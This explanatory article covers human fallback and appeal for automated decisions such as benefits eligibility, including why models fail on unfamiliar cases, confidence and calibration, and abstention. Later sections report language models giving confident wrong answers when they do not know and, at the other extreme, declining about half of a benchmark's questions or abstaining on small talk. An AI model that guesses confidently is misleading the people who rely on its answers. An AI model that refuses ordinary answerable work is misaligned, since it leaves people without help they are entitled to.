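# Human fallback and appeal for automated decisions: timely review when a system meets a case it was not built for

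## What human fallback and appeal are

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with little or no human judgment of the case. Welfare agencies use such software to check who qualifies for benefits, banks to approve credit, and employers to sort job applicants. Some systems use machine learning to infer their rules from past cases, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats both kinds alike. Its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), classes a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, whether or not the system uses AI.

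Human fallback is any process that moves a case from an automated system to a person, who decides it. An appeal is a request by the affected person for review of a decision. The two can occur together or separately. For example, a system can send a case to a caseworker before anyone has complained, and an agency can answer an appeal by running the same software again, without a person deciding the case.

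Human fallback and appeal exist because automated systems make mistakes, most often on people whose circumstances differ from those in the data the builders used for training and testing. Engineers call such an unfamiliar case an out-of-distribution input.

### From application to consequence

A benefits office might use a model to decide applications for income support. At intake, an applicant fills in an online form and proves her identity. The office's software then gathers data about her, such as tax records, wage reports and earlier claims. From this data, the model calculates a score, which estimates the probability that she qualifies. The software compares the score with a threshold set by the office, say 0.7, to decide whether to pay or refuse. The office then sends her a notice of the decision. As a consequence, she either receives the money or has to cover her rent without it.

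A case can go wrong well before the model calculates anything, as several examples collected by the White House in 2022 show. Colorado's process for unemployment benefits failed at intake because it required people to have a smartphone to verify their identity and had no human alternative readily available. Many could not get their benefits at all. In another case, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and the patient went without pain relief. The error was in the data, so even a perfect model would have repeated it.

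Unlike the other steps, the threshold is a policy choice, and nothing in the model requires it to be 0.7. Raising it will lead the office to wrongly refuse more people and wrongly pay fewer, and lowering it will do the reverse.

### The office's errors

Suppose the office receives 10,000 applications a month. Of these, 9,800 are ordinary and 200 are unusual, such as those from an applicant with three part-time employers and a spell of work abroad, or from one whose illness comes and goes. The model gets 3% of the ordinary cases wrong, or 294. It has had few unusual cases to learn from, so it gets 40% of those wrong, or 80. That makes 374 errors in 10,000 decisions, so the model is still about 96% accurate.

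An official who saw only that last figure would have little reason to worry, and would miss that an unusual applicant is about 13 times as likely as an ordinary one to get a wrong decision. Unusual applicants are 2% of the total but bear 21% of the errors. Ordinary applicants need fallback too, because there are so many of them that they bear 294 of the 374 errors.

The office's review team can handle 600 cases a month, enough to correct all 374 of the model's errors, but nobody knows which applications the model got wrong. If the team drew its 600 cases at random, it would find about 22 errors and miss the other 352. Fallback won't help much unless the office has a better way to choose cases.

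### Where a person can enter

A person can take over at four points, and each amounts to a different way of choosing.

The applicant can opt out of the automated system and ask for a human caseworker from the start. In *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) consider it fairly simple for an organization to offer a human operator wherever it installs an automated system. Getting the right people to use the option is harder, because applicants who think software is impartial and free of error may not ask for a person even when they would do better with one. Oesterling and colleagues therefore want organizations to give people the facts about both routes, including accuracy and waiting times, and not to penalize anyone for choosing the human one. But an opt-out helps only people who suspect in advance that the software will misjudge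 them.

Abstention happens later, once the system has the applicant's data. The system declines the case and passes it to a person, usually because its score is too uncertain. The applicant doesn't have to suspect a problem, but someone must have built the mechanism. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the belief that systems automatically hand over unusual cases as a false assumption. Software can register high uncertainty and still issue a decision if its designers gave it no rule for handing over. The EDPS says a welfare system should pick out applications that don't fit the standard criteria, such as those where income records conflict with declared income, then alert a human operator and transfer control where necessary. When abstention works, it lowers the overall error rate, but Oesterling and colleagues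 point to research in which it also widened the gaps between groups.

An office can also require a person to review every adverse decision before it takes effect. The refusal itself triggers the review, so neither the applicant nor the software has to notice a problem. Ballot curing similarly allows a problem to be fixed before a vote is lost. Some US election offices use software to compare the signature on a mail-in ballot with the one on file, and the software is less reliable for voters with disabilities, voters with short or hyphenated names and voters who have changed their names. According to the White House, at least 24 states had laws that let a voter fix a flagged ballot, for example with a new signature, and have it counted. The benefits office would be limited by its review capacity. Even if its review team did nothing else, it could check every refusal only if the office refused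 no more than 600 applications a month, or 6% of the total.

Appeal comes last, after the notice has gone out. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM means automated decision-making) uses the separate term "human intervention" for a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. The ICO insists that the review must be able to change the result. An override occurs when the reviewer reaches a different result and it replaces the system's output. The advantage of appeal over the other routes is that the applicant knows her own circumstances and can often see that something is wrong. But she has to receive the notice, understand it and have the energy to object. Someone the office has overpaid by mistake has little reason to appeal. And by the time a reviewer opens the file, the applicant may have gone a month without money.

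### Approving every output

In human fallback, a person decides some of the cases. This differs from what many organizations describe as human oversight, where the software decides every case and a person signs off on each decision.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the distinction precise using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. It treats the human as a source that the machine can consult, and examines whether the human's answer can change the output. In trivial monitoring, the person cannot change the output and can only let it through or stop the process. In an endpoint action, the machine does some of the work and then hands over to the person, whose answer becomes the output. In involved interaction, the machine and the person pass the work back and forth, possibly many times. In the paper's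 example of a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject one route is doing trivial monitoring, while a driver who picks from several is performing an endpoint action.

By this test, a caseworker whose screen offers only "proceed" and "halt" is a trivial monitor. Halting may prevent a wrongful refusal, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that a stop button can be a crucial safeguard. But halting leaves the applicant without a decision, so a fallback reviewer must be able to make a new one.

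The power to write a new decision is not enough if the reviewer never uses it. People tend to accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it, which is called automation bias. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated, even if a person signs the decision. It recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organization should presume that the decisions are fully automated and arrange its oversight accordingly.

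This could easily happen at the benefits office. Suppose a proper review takes an hour, so the team has 600 hours a month for reviews. If managers told the team to approve all 10,000 decisions instead, each application would get 3.6 minutes. A caseworker could hardly open the wage records in that time, let alone telephone an employer, so almost no application would get a real review even though a person approved every decision.

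An applicant may be unable to tell whether a human has any real say in her case. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. They count a human as in the loop only if that person has meaningful influence over particular cases, such as the power to override a result or simply move a case up the queue. They call a process that looks human but leaves the machine in full control "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design habit of making new objects resemble old ones. They worry about dignity, and also that people who misunderstand how a decision was made lose a meaningful chance to contest it. An applicant who believes that a caseworker has already studied her file may well see no point in asking for human review.

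Meaningful human review, then, is review by someone with the authority, evidence, training and time to reach a different result.

### The Blueprint's principle

The best-known general statement of what fallback should provide is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. It sets out five principles for automated systems that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Under the fifth, "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", people should be able to opt out in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate", and to get timely human consideration when a system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest.

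The case for the principle rests on the White House's claim that, however rigorous the tests, "there will always be situations for which the system fails." This is surely true for a benefits office, because testers can try only the situations they have thought of or have records of, and applicants keep turning up with new ones. Better testing would reduce the 374 errors, but it could not guarantee that next month's number will be zero. The claim is hard to prove for every system, and a very simple program with a short list of possible inputs might be a counterexample.

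The White House named seven requirements for human consideration and fallback.

| Requirement | What the White House asked for | What it could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | More staff and oversight where a system has more influence over people's rights, opportunities or access | A review team whose size reflects the fact that applicants live on this money |
| Accessible | A route that is easy to find and use, including for people with disabilities | A telephone line and a counter for people who could not complete the online form |
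| Convenient | No unreasonable burden compared with the automated route | No half-day journey to replace a 20-minute form |
| Equitable | Fair outcomes compared with the automated system's, and fair access for underserved communities | Regular checks on whose errors the reviewers correct |
| Timely | A review that both starts and finishes soon enough to be useful | An answer before the rent is due |
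| Effective | A new decision that takes hold in every part of the system and undoes the old one's effects | Payments start, the missing months arrive and the refusal leaves her record |
| Maintained | Support for as long as the automated system stays in use | A team that survives the next budget cut |

To meet the accessibility requirement, an organization has to test the human route with people who had trouble with the automated one, on the reasoning that they are the most likely to need it. It also has to check that people with disabilities can request a reasonable accommodation, a legally required change to a procedure that lets a person with a disability take part on equal terms. An online appeal form, for example, would not help an applicant who is appealing because she could not use the online application.

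The White House tied the standard for timeliness to the system in question and set no number of days. Where delay does immediate harm, as with voting, critical health care or withheld wages, help should be available at once or, if possible, before the harm occurs. Its model was a building manager who can come and open the door when an automated card lock fails. It also wanted organizations to publish their average and maximum waiting times, which would at least let outsiders judge whether a review was timely.

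"Effective" here refers only to what happens after a reviewer decides to overrule the system. The quality of the reviewer's judgment is covered by a separate demand for training and assessment against automation bias. The patient whose records the hospital's software had mixed up with her dog's shows why both matter. She found the explanation herself, but her doctors were afraid to override the system, so there was no new decision to carry out.

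The Blueprint was never binding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described it as a white paper that was not US government policy and created no enforceable legal right. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies operate, required agencies to follow parts of it in a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Where practicable, agencies had to provide an opt-out and a "fallback and escalation system" for people contesting AI's negative effects on them. The opt-out did not extend to AI used solely to detect fraud, and agencies could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause them undue hardship. The memo is no longer in force, so an applicant who wants to insist on a human reviewer needs a right under some other law.

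## Why automated systems fail on unfamiliar cases

The benefits office's model gets 3% of ordinary applications wrong and 40% of unusual ones. A gap like this arises largely because developers measure success as an average when they train and test models.

### What training minimizes

Developers start from a sample of past applications, each paired with the right answer. A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make its average error on the sample as small as possible. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, give the standard definition of what the program is trying to reduce. The risk of a model f is

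R(f) = E[l(f(X), Y)]

where X is a case, Y is the right answer and f(X) is the model's answer. The loss, l, is a number for how bad it is to answer f(X) when the right answer is Y. E means the average over all cases, so common cases count for more. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate.

Sorting the cases into kinds shows whose errors count. If w is the share of cases that belong to a kind, and e is the model's error rate on that kind, then

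R = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

For the benefits office this is 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0374, which gives the 374 errors in 10,000 applications.

Risk depends only on the total number of errors, so it can fall even when a model makes more errors for some people. Suppose another model gets 2.5% of ordinary cases wrong and 60% of unusual ones. Its risk is 0.98 × 0.025 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.0365, or 365 errors instead of 374. It therefore counts as the better model, even though errors for unusual applicants rise from 80 to 120.

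The rarer a kind of case is in the training data, the less it constrains the model. If a sample of 50,000 applications includes three from people paid in a foreign currency, getting all three wrong lowers the model's accuracy by 0.006 percentage points. If the sample includes none, training puts no direct constraint on how the model treats such applicants. The model will still score them, but the score will depend on patterns that fit everyone else.

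Testing usually misses the problem too, because developers tend to test a model on cases set aside at random from the same sample as its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that a good result on such a test indicates how well the model will perform overall on future cases from the same source. The model may still perform badly on a particular group of applicants, or on next year's applicants if they differ from this year's.

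### Four causes of failure

A model can fail on an unfamiliar case because the mix of cases has changed, because the right answer for the same facts has changed, because the case combines common facts in a rare way, or because the software never receives the fact that matters.

The mix of cases might change when a large employer closes and many of its former staff take several small jobs each. If unusual applications rise from 2% to 10% of the total while the error rate for each kind stays the same, the risk becomes 0.90 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.067. The office now makes 670 errors a month with no change to the software, more than its review team could correct even if it knew which decisions were wrong. Each percentage point of applications that moves from ordinary to unusual adds 37 errors a month, because the two error rates differ by 37 percentage points.

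A change in the law can change the right answer. Suppose a legislature raises the savings limit for income support from $6,000 to $10,000. Applicants with $8,000 in savings were rightly refused before the change but now qualify. A model trained on the old decisions will keep refusing them, so its error rate for this group jumps from near zero to near 100%, even though its weights haven't changed. These applicants don't look unusual, because the training sample included many people with the same savings.

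Part-time work, work abroad and long illness may each be common, yet an applicant with all three could be the first the office has seen. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million (2²⁰) possible sets of answers. At 10,000 applications a month, the office would need almost nine years to see them all, even if no two applicants gave the same answers. Unfamiliar combinations cause problems when the facts interact. The rules might treat sick pay from a foreign employer differently from both foreign wages and domestic sick pay, and a model trained only on those two would have to extrapolate.

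The missing fact is the hardest of the four. Suppose the form asks for the balance of the applicant's bank accounts, but the law counts only money she can use. One applicant has a joint account that her abusive former partner controls. The form has no field for this, so her answers are identical to those of someone who has the same balance and can use it freely. Only one of them qualifies, but software that receives just the form must treat them alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

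Hand-written rules fail as surely as learned models when the decisive fact isn't in the input. Rules can handle other kinds of change, since a programmer can rewrite a rule on the day the law changes, and rules that are correct for every kind of case still work when the mix of cases changes. A language model that reads letters instead of forms has a similar problem with missing facts. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that established methods for handling distribution shift, a difference between training cases and later ones, correct only for differences that the model can pick up from the text. The decisive fact may be missing from the text, or the model's internal representation may lose it.

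Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. A case may be ambiguous, meaning it lies close to the boundary between two answers, or novel, meaning it lies far from the training data. The case of the woman with the joint account may be neither. If 95% of people with her answers can use their money, the model can refuse her with 95% confidence, and it will be right about such forms 95% of the time.

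### Confidence far from the data

Because of how models calculate confidence, it often doesn't fall as cases become less familiar. If it fell reliably, the office could pass every low-confidence case to a person, and unfamiliar cases would do less harm.

Many models compute one score for each possible answer and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With two answers, the confidence in refusal is

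eʳ / (eʳ + eᵖ)

where r is the score for refusing and p is the score for paying. Equal scores give 50%, and only the gap between them matters.

Now suppose the model uses the number of payslips an applicant received in the past year. In the training sample, people with more payslips had steadier work and were less likely to qualify. Nobody had more than 52, or one a week. For an applicant with n payslips, the score for refusing is n/26 and the score for paying is 2 − n/26.

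| Payslips in the year | Score for refusing | Score for paying | Confidence in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 39 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 52 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 104 | 4 | −2 | 99.75% |
| 156 | 6 | −4 | 99.995% |

An applicant with three small jobs that each pay weekly gets 156 payslips a year, but may well earn less than someone with one full-time job. Nobody in the training sample resembled her, yet the model assigns higher confidence to refusing her than it did to its decision on anyone in the sample.

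Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks behaves this way. These networks are built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero if their input is negative and otherwise output the input unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for each answer changes at a constant rate along any straight line. If you start from any case and keep scaling up its numbers, you eventually enter a region and stay in it. From there, the lead of the score with the greatest slope grows without limit, so the network's confidence in that answer approaches 100%. The theorem covers almost every direction, on the mild condition that no region gives two answers exactly the same slopes.

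Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't solve this. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant. Dividing by 5 would cut the confidence for the applicant with 156 payslips from 99.995% to 88%, and for someone with 52 payslips from 88% to 60%. The applicant with 156 payslips would still have the highest confidence, so any threshold high enough to send her case to a person would also send everyone else's.

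Hein and colleagues also measured the confidence of a network they had trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds and 80% on photographs of house numbers, where none of the ten answers could be right. That drop was too small to make confidence a good filter. A threshold that let through 95% of the familiar photographs would also have let through 78% of the house numbers.

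The theorem strictly applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, such as income, and not to yes-or-no answers. High confidence is also avoidable. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, which score a case by its closeness to stored training examples, give every answer about the same confidence far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proved that adding an extra class to a network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

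Such remedies work best on inputs that are obviously unlike the training data. When Hein and colleagues trained their network to give low confidence on random noise, its average confidence dropped from 80% to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on photographs from a related collection with different categories. An unusual application looks far more like an ordinary one than like noise, so the office should expect a result closer to the second.

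A model's estimate of its margin of error can fail in the same way. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes a tool that predicts how fast a computer cluster will run a language model. Its predictions were off by about 6% for the kinds of setup it had data on, and by 24% to 46% for five setups outside that range. None of the error margins it gave for those five contained the true value. A separate measure of how far each setup was from the known data flagged all five, but five cases are too few to estimate how often it would flag such setups. Systems can use distance measures to decide when to pass a case to a person. However, Montreuil (2026) warns in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* that trained rules for handing cases to experts can also get worse when the cases change.

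### Shortcuts and equally good models

A model can also do well on familiar cases for the wrong reason. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, so ink was an excellent clue in the training photographs. Ink would be no use for a patient whom no doctor had examined yet, which is when a diagnostic tool is needed. Features that predict the answer in the training data but have no lasting connection with it are called shortcuts.

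If a local charity helps people apply for benefits and takes on only strong cases, its address on a form will predict approval. The benefits office's system could easily give higher scores to forms with that address. If so, when the charity closes, people with equally strong cases will get lower scores because their forms no longer include it.

Retraining the model on the same records would probably produce the same shortcut, because the shortcut does reduce the average error. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a different problem, underspecification, in which many models fit the training data equally well and chance determines which one training produces. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infected. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 a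 day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. The two diseases look the same in early case counts, yet models that fit those counts identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

D'Amour and colleagues tested how much this matters in large networks by training 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary starting point for training. All were about 76% accurate on the standard test. The researchers also tested them on a harder collection of images, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. On average, two classifiers disagreed on 51% of the harder images, compared with 25% of the standard test images in the same categories.

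The same thing happened with medical models. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic model that predicts pressure inside the eye, mostly from British people's data. The versions did about equally well on other British people, but their performance on that group barely predicted their performance on people from other backgrounds (correlation 0.135). In another experiment, two models for detecting diabetic eye disease had nearly identical confidence patterns on images from the four camera types in their training data, but clearly different patterns on images from a fifth.

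An unusual applicant's result may therefore depend on a random number. Two offices could train models on the same records and report the same accuracy, yet one might pay her while the other refused. Neither office would find this out unless it tested its model on people like her.

### Current language models

Language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text, are much more capable than a model trained only on an office's old files. They can read a letter, follow a written rule and explain an answer. They also fail differently, and more of the evidence about how they fail comes from tests than from mathematical proofs.

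In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. They then estimated how often a model would make no mistakes in a whole family if it tried each of the four questions four times. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

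Some drop is inevitable when one wrong answer in 16 counts as failure. If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because errors tend to recur on the same questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, counting a question as solved if any of four tries succeeded raised the score only from 97.8% to 97.9%. An agency that handles an appeal by running the same model again should expect the model to repeat most of its mistakes.

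Buying a second model may not help much. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three questions together produced 11. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, ignoring a detail that the question had changed. An unusual applicant's file can similarly match a familiar pattern except for one fact.

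These figures don't give an error rate for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. People working alone without tools got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models. But people and models tended to struggle with different things. Models nearly always solved the logic problems on which people did worst, and were relatively poor at counting objects, which people found easy. This gives some support for human fallback, because a reviewer who is no more accurate than the software overall can still catch errors that the software keeps making.

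Only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal. Earlier tests had also found that models rarely abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, some made by deleting necessary information from solvable problems. On a set of medical questions with missing context, the models almost never abstained. Larger models did hardly better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are mainly useful as history.

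Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucinations on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

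Developers can evidently train models to admit when they don't know an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) looked at the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measured how often it had given a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rates for the two most accurate models of the time, Grok 4 and GPT-5, were 64% and 81%. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4%. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily guess less, however. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, is right on 79% of the questions, but its net score of 67 implies that it is wrong on about 12%, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The test covers only factual recall, so a low rate doesn't show that a model would notice a missing fact in a benefits file.

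Too much abstention is also a problem. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intervention on models' internal activity that raised abstention on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions from 0–44% to 88–98%, but also raised it on small talk from at most 14% to at least 64%. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that several models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer about half of its questions. If the benefits office's software declined half its cases, it would send 5,000 a month to a team that can handle 600.

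The office could instead ask the model how confident it is and set a threshold. That works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. On one set of factual questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the confidence that models stated in words was off by 59 percentage points on average, and by 71 for reasoning models. Statistical estimates did far better, some coming within 8 points. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, which estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, don't consistently carry over to a new domain, for example from factual questions to mathematics. The training method in *CALIBER* (2026) improved confidence estimates on tasks unlike those in the training data, though the paper notes that calibration on such tasks remains difficult.

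An office may not be able to look up how its model performs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers regularly release language models and benchmarks without checking calibration, although most benchmarks already produce what the check requires: a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was correct.

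### Whether more data will solve the problem

There is a good deal of truth in the argument that unfamiliar cases are a temporary problem because larger models with more data will leave fewer of them. D'Amour and colleagues found that a larger image model, trained on far more pictures, disagreed with its retrained copies about half as often on the harder collection. In Kelly and colleagues' strict test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% of the families right and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, got 73.7%. And if the office could cut its error rate on unusual cases from 40% to 3%, a change in the mix of cases would no longer matter, because the overall error rate would be 3% for any mix.

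The strength of the argument depends on the cause of the failure. More data works well when the mix of cases has changed, provided it includes enough of the rare kinds. It helps less with rare combinations, because each extra yes-or-no question on the form doubles the number of possible sets of answers. A model that can work out an answer from the rules without having seen a similar case is more promising there. The same ability would help when the law changes. Training on a million more refusals under the old $6,000 limit would only reinforce the error, whereas a language model given the new rule could apply it on the first day.

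Some facts are rare in any collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, and the terms of a small foreign employer's sick-pay scheme may well be such facts. Adding more text will repeat some of these facts but also introduce others that appear only once.

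Extra computing time can't replace missing information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a limit for a model that thinks for longer without looking anything up. If there are m equally likely answers and the model's existing knowledge provides an amount of information I about which is right, its chance of answering correctly is at most (I + log 2) / log m, however long it thinks. With 1,000 possible answers and no information, the limit is about 10%, so a model that answers every question will get at least about 90% wrong. The formula sets no useful limit on a choice between paying and refusing, where a coin toss is right half the time. It is more useful for questions with many possible answers, such as how much of the money in a joint account an applicant can really use.

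Kalai and colleagues stress that a model can avoid errors of this kind by answering "I don't know", but someone still has to decide the benefits case. Unlike a fixed form, a language model could also ask the applicant follow-up questions and obtain some of the missing facts. But the woman with the joint account may be the only person who knows that her balance is misleading, and unless a question happens to cover this, the office will find out only if she has a way to report it.

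## How a system can pass a case to a person

Software can't pick out the woman with the joint account from her form, but it can pick out many other doubtful cases before issuing a decision. To do this, it needs a score that ranks cases by how doubtful they are and a threshold that determines how many go to a person.

### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for setting the threshold weighs the cost of a review against the cost of a mistake. C. K. Chow developed it in papers of 1957 and 1970 on character recognition. Let p be the chance that the model's decision is wrong, k the cost of a review and m the cost of a mistake. Deciding the case automatically costs p × m on average, and passing it to a reviewer who is always right costs k. The model should therefore abstain when

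p > k / m

If a review costs $50 and a mistake costs $500, the threshold for review is a 10% chance of error, so the model should pass every case with confidence below 90% to a person. If a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, because the applicant may lose her home, and a wrongful payment still costs $500, the office should review refusals with more than a 2.5% chance of error and payments with more than a 10% chance.

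Someone has to decide how heavily to weigh a mistake against a review. The office pays for reviews, but the applicant bears most of the harm from a wrongful refusal, so an office that counts only its own expenses will review too few refusals. An office with a fixed number of reviews also makes this choice, perhaps without noticing. If it reviews the 500 cases with the highest chance of error, and the 500th has a 15% chance, it has weighed a mistake 6.7 times as heavily as a review.

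Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss only if p is the true chance of error. In practice, p is usually estimated from the model's confidence, which can be close to 100% even for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, define both with a selector g, where g(X) is 1 if the system decides case X and 0 if it abstains:

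coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[l(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Suppose the benefits office keeps 100 of its 600 monthly reviews for appeals and audits and uses the other 500 for cases the software passes on. The software's coverage is then 95%. If the software picked the 500 at random, the selective risk would still be 3.74%. If it picked perfectly, all 374 errors would be among the 500, and the selective risk would be zero.

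Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study how far real systems fall short of perfectly choosing which cases to answer and which to pass on. They show that the shortfall is at most the sum of five parts.

| Part | Cause | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The input doesn't determine the right answer | The woman with the joint account |
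| Approximation | The model is too simple for the true rule | Foreign sick pay that the model treats like foreign wages |
| Ranking | Some wrong decisions score as safer than right ones | The applicant with 156 payslips, whose refusal has 99.995% confidence |
| Sampling | The office has few checked cases from which to set its threshold | A threshold based on 200 audited files |
| Training flaws and shift | Training stops short of the best model, or the cases change | Refusals that follow the old savings limit |

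Recalibrating a model's confidence does little to improve abstention, because abstention depends on how the confidence scores rank the cases. Temperature scaling, for example, never changes that ranking when there are only two possible answers, so the 500 people whose cases have the lowest confidence scores would stay the same.

Rabanser and Papernot tested this on photographs in 100 categories, using three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling made the confidence figures more accurate but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging the answers of five separately trained networks reduced it the most, because averaging changes how the cases are ranked. They also tested networks on artificially corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. The shortfall grew as the images became less like the training data, and abstention stopped separating easy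 cases from hard ones. They advise combining abstention with more robust ranking or with a way to detect when images differ from the training data.

### Distance, density and likelihood ratio

A novelty check measures how unlike the training data a case is, whatever the model's confidence.

The simplest kind of check measures how far a case is from past cases. One version finds the most similar past cases and measures the distance to them. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a case is from the average, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. If past applicants had 40 payslips a year on average, with a standard deviation of 12, an applicant with 156 is 9.7 standard deviations away. A distance check would send her case to a person even though the model gives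 refusal a probability close to 1.

For photographs or letters, software usually measures the distance between features, which are the numbers a network computes just before its answer. This check can detect only differences that the network has learned to represent.

Density checks estimate how common a case is among familiar cases and flag the rare ones. A likelihood ratio divides how common the case would be among unfamiliar cases by how common it is among familiar ones. The two methods can disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one measurement. Familiar cases follow a bell curve centered on 0 and unfamiliar cases follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density check treats −2 and 2 the same because they are equally rare among familiar cases. The likelihood ratio is e^(2x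 − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. A case at −2 is therefore almost certainly familiar, and reviewing it for novelty would waste the reviewer's time.

The likelihood ratio makes better use of reviews, but to calculate it the office would have to know what unfamiliar cases look like. It may know this for people with foreign employers, but it can't know it for a kind of person who has never applied.

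### How the office spends 500 reviews

The effect of a novelty check depends on whose cases it moves to the front of the review queue. Suppose that reviewers are always right, and that the model is wrong in 20% of ordinary cases where its confidence is low and in 40% of unusual cases, whatever its confidence.

If the office picks cases by confidence alone, 60 of its 500 reviews go to unusual applicants and 440 to ordinary ones. Reviewers correct 24 errors among the unusual cases (40% of 60) and 88 among the ordinary ones (20% of 440). If the office adds a novelty check, 160 reviews go to unusual applicants and 340 to ordinary applicants with low-confidence decisions. Reviewers then correct 64 errors among the unusual cases and 68 among the ordinary ones.

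| | No review | Confidence alone | With a novelty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cases reviewed | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Ordinary cases reviewed | 0 | 440 | 340 |
| Errors left among unusual cases | 80 | 56 | 16 |
| Errors left among ordinary cases | 294 | 206 | 226 |
| All errors left | 374 | 262 | 242 |

The novelty check reduces total errors only slightly, from 262 to 242. But errors fall by about 70% among unusual applicants, from 56 to 16, and rise by 20 among ordinary applicants. A manager who judged the check by total errors would see an 8% improvement and might decide it wasn't worth buying.

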